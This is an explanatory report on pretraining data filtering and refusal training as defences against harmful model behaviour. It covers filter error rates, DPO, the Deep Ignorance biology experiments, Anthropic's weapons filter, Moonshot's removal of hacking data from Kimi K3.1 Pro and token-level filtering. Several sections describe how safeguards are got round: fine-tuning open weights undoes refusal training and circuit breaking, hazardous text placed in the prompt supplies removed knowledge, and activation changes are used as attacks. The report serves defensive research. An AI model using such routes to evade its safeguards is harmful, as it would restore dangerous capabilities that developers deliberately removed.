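# Limits of pretraining data filtering and refusal training as defences against harmful and unequal model behaviour

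## The two defences and the kinds of failure they are meant to prevent

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. They learn to do this from very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web, which contains weapons information, racial abuse and many everyday stereotypes. A model can reproduce any of this material. Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted material before the model learns from it. Refusal training then teaches the trained model to decline requests that its developer judges harmful. Developers add other safeguards around a model, such as programs that block dangerous requests to a hosted service, but these two defences shape the model itself.

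They act at different points in training. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, a program feeds the model passages from the corpus (the whole collection of training text), split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training lowers the quantity

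$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model assigns. Nothing in this formula separates a fact worth learning from one worth leaving out. The scale is also far beyond what people could read and check: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text behind that model at more than 10 trillion tokens.

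Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. Post-training, the later and much smaller stages of training, turns the base model into an assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, further training on a smaller dataset.

Filtering happens before pretraining. A developer who later finds that the filter missed something must either pretrain again, at great cost, or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model, which is called unlearning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, give the difficulty of unlearning as their reason for filtering the pretraining data. Refusal training is part of post-training, so a developer can revise it at modest cost. Anyone else who has the weights can revise it too, which matters for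 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run and retrain.

### How a filter works

A filter keeps or removes each document in the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter they built to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. It has all the usual parts.

Filtering begins with a word list. The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched every document in the corpus for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining corpus, stayed in without further checks. A word search takes very little compute, but it is crude, because a word like "pathogen" appears in school textbooks as well as in weapons research.

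Documents with two or more listed terms therefore go on to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories. O'Brien and colleagues used 198,184 examples. Experts labelled the hazardous documents and the ordinary biology, and a language model labelled the general text. The classifier estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that each document is hazardous. The developer picks a threshold, and the program deletes every document that scores above it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model.

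Other developers rearrange these parts or leave some out. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used no word list in their final filter and ran a classifier over the entire corpus. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model working from written instructions, did best on their test documents, but it cost too much to run at that scale, so they used a much smaller model. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveys 55 technical reports on language models and finds eight kinds of filtering strategy. One uses only a fixed list of offensive terms and flags any sentence that contains one of them. Another deletes whatever comes from banned web addresses. Quality filters keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or other approved sources and discard the rest.

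Every filter misses some harmful documents and wrongly flags some harmless ones. Because harmful documents are rare, the wrongly flagged documents can far outnumber the missed ones. Suppose that 0.1% of a corpus of one billion documents is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would miss 50,000 harmful documents and flag about 20 million harmless ones.

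| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 19,980,000 | 979,020,000 | 999,000,000 |
| Total | 20,930,000 | 979,070,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, here 95%. Precision is the share of removed documents that really were harmful, and here it is 950,000 out of 20,930,000, or about 4.5%. The filter throws away some 21 harmless documents for each harmful one. In general, with a base rate $b$ of harmful documents, recall $r$ and a false-flag rate $f$,

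$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

When $b$ is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless $f$ is tiny too. To make even half of the deletions correct at the same recall, the developer in this example would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to just under 0.1%. Raising the threshold reduces false flags, but it also lets more harmful documents through.

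False alarms tend to fall on text that resembles the filter's target, such as vaccine research when the target is bioweapons, or victims' accounts when it is abuse. Losing these 20 million documents can therefore matter more than losing a random 2% of the corpus, which would make little difference to a developer. The 50,000 harmful documents that remain are not a random sample either. In a two-stage filter, a harmful document that avoids the listed words never reaches the classifier, so the recall of the whole filter cannot exceed that of the word list. If the list catches 97% of harmful documents and the classifier catches 98% of those, overall recall is about 95%, as in the example.

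### How developers train refusals

Refusal training usually starts with people, or another model, writing harmful requests and pairing each with a suitable refusal. The developer then fine-tunes the model on these pairs with the same next-token objective as in pretraining, applied to the response. The dataset also needs harmless requests with full answers, including some that look alarming at first, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Without them, the model may learn to refuse harmless requests, which is called false refusal.

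In preference training, which comes next, the developer collects two responses to the same request, and a rater, either a person or a model, marks the better one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, a separate model that scores responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can spoil the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that needs no separate reward model.

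The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, starts from the same goal as RLHF: raise the reward $r(x,y)$ of response $y$ to request $x$, but pay a penalty for drifting away from a fixed earlier copy of the model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible model for a given reward has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right),$$

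where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z(x)$ is a constant for each request that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In that difference $Z(x)$, which no one could compute in practice, cancels out. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

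$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the request, for example one for instructions to grow a dangerous pathogen.
- $y_w$ is the response that the rater preferred (the "winner"), here a short refusal.
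- $y_l$ is the response that the rater rejected (the "loser"), here a list of laboratory steps.
- $D$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to request $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, usually the model as it stood after the example refusals.
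- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

In the pathogen example with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and the reference start out identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training then makes the refusal ten times as probable as under the reference, and the laboratory steps one tenth as probable, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46$ and the loss falls to about 0.49. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would lower the loss to about 0.10. Moving further from the reference would then reduce the loss only slightly, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its reference.

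The loss depends only on how probable the two responses are. It does not measure whether the model retains the facts behind the laboratory steps, and later fine-tuning can make the rejected response probable again. The loss also covers only the requests in $D$, so a developer has to test whether the model declines similar requests in other wording, languages and settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar inputs, compared with training on an explicit reward.

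### Knowledge, tendencies and unequal behaviour

People use both defences against failures that have little in common. Hazardous knowledge means specific facts or procedures that could help someone cause serious harm, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily. This knowledge appears in a fairly small body of specialist text, so removing that text could plausibly keep the model from learning it.

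A harmful tendency is a disposition that requires no rare facts. A model can produce racial abuse, or go along with a plan to defraud a pensioner, using common vocabulary. Harmful knowledge and a harmful tendency can occur separately. A model may be able to explain how to make a poison but never volunteer it, or readily try to help a poisoner but lack useful information. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two when they suggest future uses of filtering. They write that deleting papers on how AI systems could deceive people might leave models "less capable of such behaviors, and less inclined to engage in them". Evidence that filtering has one of these effects does not establish that it has the other.

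Unequal behaviour is a difference in accuracy, refusal or portrayal that depends on which group a person belongs to. It takes several forms:

- Some users get worse answers. Two people ask the same question, and the one who writes in a less prestigious dialect, or mentions having little schooling, gets a less accurate answer or a refusal.
- Some targets get weaker protection. A model declines to write an insult about one religion and writes it about another.
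- Some groups get stereotyped portrayals. Asked for a story about a nurse and a surgeon, a model makes the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man every time.

Unequal behaviour poses a particular problem for both defences because often no single response reveals it. A story with a female nurse is unobjectionable on its own, and the pattern shows only across many stories in which the nurse is female. A filter scores one document at a time, and a rater in preference training compares two responses to one request. Neither step compares how the model treats different groups unless the developer adds that comparison.

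Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) already drew these distinctions in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, an early survey from the AI company DeepMind. They list stereotypes, toxic language and worse performance for some social groups as separate risks, and put deliberate misuse in another category. They trace the first group of risks largely to training corpora that contain harmful language and overrepresent some identities. Filtering would seem to help, but they warn that measures against toxic speech can lower a model's performance for some social groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier make a related distinction within the corpus, between text that portrays a group badly and text in which the group hardly appears. Deleting hostile passages about a group addresses the bad portrayal but can also leave less text about the group overall.

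### What developers disclose

Several large developers report using both defences. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data, followed by fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. OpenAI also used both for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI removed some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that the company reused the filters it had built for the earlier GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) explains that filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", and that most of the company's effective measures came after pretraining.

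Developers differ in how much they emphasise each defence. xAI pretrained Grok 4 Fast on a general-purpose corpus and then trained it on demonstrations of correct refusals, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The Chinese company Moonshot has gone further with filtering than most. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from both the pretraining corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while trying to keep general coding skill. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability, since a developer can do little to restrict a model once others have copies.

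Companies publish very little about their filters. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification" in a short passage on training data, without naming what the classifiers look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on its filtering pipeline, which names only one purpose, reducing personal information. According to the public summary of Astra's training content, which European Union law requires, OpenAI's measures to remove illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The summary gives no word list, threshold, error rate or count of deleted documents, so an outsider could not fill in any cell of the table above for Astra.

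Developers have become less open about their filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the developers of some earlier models released both filtered and unfiltered data, while recent reports tend to offer a generic sentence or two. For ten of the models they surveyed, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, they found no filtering strategy in the documentation, so it is unclear whether the developers used one. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, including how and why they process data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was one of the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and the addition of several companies, but some companies scored in both years, including Amazon and Mistral, also received lower scores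 in 2025.

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, attributes the silence about filtering to competition and worries about copyright. Because of this silence, most public evidence on filtering comes from researchers who build their own filters or examine open datasets. Refusals are easier to study from outside, since anyone with access to a model can send it requests and count how many it answers.

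## Removing dual-use biology from the training data

Dual-use biology is knowledge that serves medicine but could also help someone make a weapon, such as how a virus adapts to spread through the air. Much of it appears in research papers with a distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can find it more easily than most harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used dual-use biology to test whether filtering can protect open-weight models. Earlier safeguards for such models came from post-training, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could undo them. (Each step adjusts the weights once, after the model processes a batch of text.) The researchers expected that knowledge a model had never learned would be much harder to bring out than knowledge it had been trained not to reveal.

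### Training with and without the biology

The researchers trained a set of models from scratch with the same design and amount of text, changing only the filter. Each model has 6.9 billion weights and processed 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from an English web corpus of about 410 million documents. The last 50 billion, in a final stage called annealing, included many more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of instructions. One run took about five days on 128 graphics processors (GPUs). The models are smaller and less capable than commercial ones. The researchers trained them only until the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a public test of hazardous biology, and used the rest of their computing budget to train filtered versions.

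The filter described earlier combines a word list with a classifier, but the strictest version tested used only the word list. This "strong filter" deleted every document containing two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. A "weak filter" handled the pretraining documents the same way but sent the flagged annealing documents to the classifier, which cleared nearly half of them, so the filter deleted only 4.96% of the annealing documents. Another version used the classifier at both stages.

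The word list had 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" (the family that includes Ebola) but also broad terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On a test set in which about a third of the documents were hazardous, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share was probably much lower on the web corpus, where hazardous text is rarer. A version that deleted only documents the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be hazardous removed 0.94% of the pretraining corpus. If those ratings are right, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter deleted were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted such losses to let as little hazardous text through as possible. A filter that removes single tokens instead of whole documents could in principle lose less harmless text.

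### A harmless test for dangerous knowledge

A test of real weapons knowledge would have to contain that knowledge, and anyone who read it could learn from it. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of a 2024 benchmark called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, avoids this problem by using questions about harmless facts closely related to the dangerous ones. Experts developed its 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, gene delivery and the history of bioweapons. One question asks which viral gene carrier works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which matters for gene therapy. A low score suggests that a model also lacks the related dangerous knowledge. However, the test measures only factual recall, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that giving real help with a weapon may require other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

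WMDP-Bio is a four-option test, so random guessing gives a score of 25%. The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. They then showed three other language models the four answers without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. A model could therefore do well on the test with little knowledge of virology, so a filter that had worked might seem to have failed.

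To deal with this, the researchers built two stricter versions. For one, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the other, they hid the options. The program gives the model a question $q$ followed by a single answer $a$, measures how probable the model finds that answer, and repeats this for the other three. It scores an answer of $n$ tokens, $a_1, \dots, a_n$, as

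$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

and counts the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ makes long and short answers comparable, since every extra token lowers the total probability. The model never sees the four answers side by side, so it cannot pick one out by comparing them. This completion test has 1,076 questions, because the researchers had to leave out those that make no sense without the options, such as questions with "Both A and C" as an answer.

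The stricter versions showed considerably less remaining knowledge than the original test suggested. The model with the strong filter scored 40% on the full original test, with 49% on the 405 easily guessed questions and about 35% on the other 868. On the completion test it scored 24%, no better than guessing.

### What the filtered models lost and kept

The researchers compared the models on the two stricter tests and on four general ones. The general tests cover academic subjects (MMLU), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), reading comprehension (LAMBADA) and plausible continuations of ordinary situations (HellaSwag).

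| Model | Multiple choice, easily guessed questions removed | Completion test | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier at both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

General ability stayed much the same. The strong filter lowered the average score by about half a point and the MMLU score from 44.9% to 43.2%. The other two filters raised the average, mostly through higher scores on LAMBADA, but these rises are hard to attribute to filtering because a single training run can do better or worse on one test by chance. O'Brien and colleagues caution that deleting so much text may have changed the models in ways that these tests do not measure.

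Filtered models stayed nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice. Since they scored close to chance on the completion test, part of that margin probably comes from skill at taking tests. Multiple-choice scores could also understate what the models knew, because the filter might have deleted so many examples of biology questions that the models no longer knew how to answer them. To check, the researchers gave the unfiltered model and the weak-filter model extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, from which they had removed the listed terms. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them hardly changed. Lack of practice therefore does not explain the weak-filter model's lower score.

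### Resistance to retraining

A low score at release gives little protection if a user can restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned their own models on the 24,453 hazardous papers they had used to build the word list. Each attack ran through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The papers include sources that the benchmark's creators used to write WMDP-Bio questions, so the models were trained on material close to the test.

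The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining throughout, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences the researchers tried. Companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents for purposes unrelated to weapons, and earlier research had found that even this can disable safeguards. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the post-training defences quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not rise.

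In one test, filtering did worse than a rival defence. The researchers searched for small changes to a model's activations (the numbers inside the network) that would push it towards correct answers. These changes raised the filtered models' scores on multiple choice but not on the completion test. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out a general skill at answering multiple-choice questions, not hidden knowledge of biology.

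O'Brien and colleagues doubt that resisting 10,000 steps of attack is enough. They write that 300 million tokens is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), compared with roughly 15,600 to train the model. Anyone able to run 100 steps already has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost.

The researchers think that getting good training material may be the main obstacle for an attacker. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless subjects, cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous text would require rarer expertise, which might be hard to find. But nobody knows how much of this text an attacker would need or how much it would help, and the researchers leave this for later work. Their attacks also show only the minimum that a determined attacker could achieve, since a better method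 might recover more. They did not test how the result changes with model size. A much larger model might learn more from the fragments that a filter misses, or from the same retraining.

### Information in the prompt, and circuit breaking

A model can answer questions about a scientific paper it was not trained on if a user pastes the paper into the prompt or a search tool fetches it. To measure this, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The "closed-book" test gave a model only the question, and the "open-book" test added the abstract.

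The filtered models did well on the open-book test, as the unfiltered model did, because the filter had removed biology but left their reading ability intact. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can look up the right paper may gain little from having a model repeat it. The concern is greater when a model can find the material itself, as many AI agents now can. A developer that keeps its weights private could make use of this reading ability by serving a filtered model to everyone and giving only trusted researchers access to a database of the missing biology.

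Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on what happens inside a model as it reads. It is a post-training method that aims to scramble the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving other processing alone. When a model reads a passage $x$, each layer of the network produces a list of activations, which one can treat as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Call the original model's activations at some layer $h(x)$ and those of the model in training $h'(x)$. Training adds small adjustable matrices to several layers and tries to reduce two penalties:

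$$\text{harmless text: } \lVert h'(x) - h(x) \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{harmful text: } \max\!\big(0,\ \cos(h'(x), h(x))\big)$$

The penalty on harmless text is the distance between the two arrows, so the model should process such text as before. The penalty on harmful text is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose the activations had only two dimensions and $h(x) = (3, 4)$. Turning this into $h'(x) = (4, -3)$ gives a cosine of zero, because $3 \times 4 + 4 \times (-3) = 0$, so a harmful passage would receive no penalty. For a harmless passage, the same turn would give a penalty of about 7.1, the distance between the two points. Later layers learned to process hazardous biology from activations in the old direction and can make little use of activations in the new one.

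The researchers also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training. This method alters the model's activations during training to try to make it produce the unwanted output, and the model learns to resist the changes. Circuit breaking performed about equally well overall with and without this addition.

Filtering alone could not stop models from answering open-book questions, but models that also had circuit breaking often failed to answer them, even with the answer in the prompt. The combination also worked better than either defence alone when the researchers put example questions and answers in the prompt or altered the activations directly. The methods seem to complement each other because filtering keeps facts out of the weights, so retraining has little to recover, while circuit breaking interferes with the use of facts from any source, including the prompt.

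When the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and then gave them the open-book test, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking. This is probably because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstract in the test then supplies the information the filter removed. The attack is realistic for open-weight models, since anyone who can fine-tune one can also put text in its prompt.

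### False documents

If leaving out true information helps, teaching false information might help more, because a model that had learned wrong facts about dangerous viruses would have to unlearn them before it could be useful to an attacker. Anthropic had reported earlier in 2025 that fine-tuning on invented documents could change what a model believed, and O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on a larger scale. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the hazardous papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one that was radically changed and filled with references to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing stage of models with the strong filter.

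The false documents gave no clear benefit beyond filtering, though they seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn hazardous biology under attack. In many cases they raised scores on the hazardous-biology test. False facts should not teach a model true ones, so the researchers looked for the cause in their method. The documents may have made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary of biology to guess better on the test. Claude also rewrote each paper separately, so the errors were inconsistent across documents, and the models may never have formed a consistent false belief. A set of documents that all made the same false claims might work better, but it would take much more careful design.

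### Anthropic's filter for weapons information

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried filtering out material on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples. They tested each pair on multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. At the threshold they chose, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure.

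They describe this as a 33% reduction, although the accuracy itself fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9% of 33.7. The difference lies in the starting point. A model that knows nothing can still get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so only the part of the score above 25% can reflect knowledge. The share of that part that filtering left in place is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with filtering} - 25\%}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - 25\%} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

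Filtering therefore removed about a third of the score above chance. This is the more meaningful figure, because even a model with no relevant knowledge would have scored only 8.7 points lower. It is also less certain than the accuracies, since the cut could be as small as 25% or as large as 41% if both accuracies are off by the full margin in opposite directions. Shortcuts like those in WMDP-Bio would add to the uncertainty. For example, if a model could score 28% without relevant knowledge, the filter would have removed about half of the unfiltered model's relevant knowledge.

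The same calculation puts the two studies on one scale:

| Study | Filter and test | Without filter | With filter | Share of above-chance score removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Strong filter, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Strong filter, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | all |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weak filter, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
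| O'Brien and colleagues | Weak filter, completion | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic's filter, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

The models, subjects and questions all differed, so Anthropic's smaller effect does not mean that its filter was worse. Chen and colleagues also chose a threshold that caused no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless ability, including the chemistry and biology questions that they expected an overzealous filter to damage first. They found that other thresholds balanced safety and usefulness differently. Only mathematics had unclear results, with scores rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

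To choose a classifier, Chen and colleagues had a model write harmful and harmless documents and measured each candidate's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and the smaller, cheaper model they ended up using scored 0.94. When they added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a further check on the smaller model's decisions, the language model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained without any filter, although the extra check should have improved the filter. They suspect that the test documents differed too much from real web pages. A developer therefore cannot rely on a classifier's test score to predict how a filter will affect a model, and pretraining a model to find out is expensive. Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of whether retraining would restore the missing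 knowledge.

### Hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how much less filtering can achieve when the target is a skill. Maier (2026) gives the fullest account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. During training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks, and removed both for the public release.

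Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without these removals. In a controlled setting, each model had up to three attempts to build working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81.0%, so the removals doubled the failure rate. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removals thus cancelled about a sixth of the gain over K3.

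The result looks better when measured against Moonshot's limited aim of not advancing the frontier. Constantin reports that a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, and Moonshot says that the best closed models remain ahead. The released model still has considerable skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a leading Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest range.

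One explanation for the small effect is that a model can rebuild hacking skill from general programming ability. Someone who attacks software has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it behaves on unexpected input and test ideas until one succeeds. A good programmer does much the same to fix a bug. The released model's gain over K3, from 33.3% to 81.0%, fits this account because Moonshot had removed the security material from the added training. Maier similarly reports that the hacking ability arose from general training data. But this explanation is an inference, since Moonshot's comparison does not show where the remaining ability came from.

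At least three other explanations fit the same numbers. The model may have learned about security before Moonshot removed anything. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, and Maier places the removals in the reinforcement learning and in mid-training, a stage between the main pretraining and post-training. Neither removal could take out what K3 had learned in its original pretraining. The filter may also have missed some security material. Finally, the test gave the model a good deal of information, in the form of the program's source code and a short hint. This resembles the open-book test in biology, where filtering gave no protection.

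The biology results cannot show whether programming ability alone is enough to make a model skilled at hacking, because the models were hundreds of times smaller and were tested on facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge confined to a small part of the corpus, and probably does not work for broad tendencies such as toxicity. Hacking skill fits neither description well. To find out whether programming ability is enough, a developer would have to pretrain a model without security text, give it the same programming practice as K3.1 Pro, and run the same test.

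## Filtering single tokens, and other changes to pretraining

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even when only a small part is unwanted, such as two sentences on E. coli in an article about a high-tech farm. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried deleting only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to show real weapons knowledge, so they tried to remove knowledge of medicine instead, while keeping knowledge of biology. They defined medicine as including symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and disease, but not public health or the genetics of other species.

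The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and were trained on a corpus of educational web pages. About 77% of the documents contained medical tokens, but the document classifier flagged only 18% as medical. About half of the tokens in the flagged documents were not medical. By these figures, document filtering discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical tokens in more than half of the documents.

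### Masking and replacing tokens

Rathi and Radford tested two ways of removing a flagged token. The first, loss masking, leaves the text as it is but drops the flagged tokens from the training objective:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is flagged} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", a filter might flag "inserted the catheter". With the first method, training never rewards the model for predicting "catheter", but the word is still in the input when the model predicts "before lunch", so the model may learn something about catheters. The second method, token removal, prevents this by also replacing every flagged token with the same meaningless placeholder. This keeps the medical words out of the model's input, but the model has to learn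 from sentences with missing words.

Both methods need a label for every token, and there are too many tokens to label by hand. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Other researchers had already trained this one on Google's Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the roughly 600 with medical descriptions. Rathi and Radford labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features very strongly. They then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one medical feature, even weakly, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. The labels therefore cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", where a word list would catch only "catheter".

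Running a model of that size over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so a much smaller classifier was trained on the labels. It combines two small language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, because whether "virus" is a medical or a computing term may depend on words later in the sentence. The classifier's F1 score on web pages was 0.89, measured against the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

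### Compute slowdown

A rise in loss on medical text is hard to interpret by itself, so Rathi and Radford converted it into computation. Suppose that a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation $C_f$, reaches a certain loss on medical articles, and that an unfiltered model needs only $C_b$ to reach the same loss. Then

$$\text{compute slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

The largest models trained with token removal predicted medical articles about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

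These factors are much larger than the differences in loss behind them, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 1.56 times as high ($7000^{0.05}$), and a 30-fold slowdown a loss 1.19 times as high. The 7,000-fold figure is probably also rough. The 1.8-billion-weight model took around 900 times as much computation as the 61-million-weight one, so a 7,000-fold reduction is outside the range tested, and estimating it seems to require extending the trend line.

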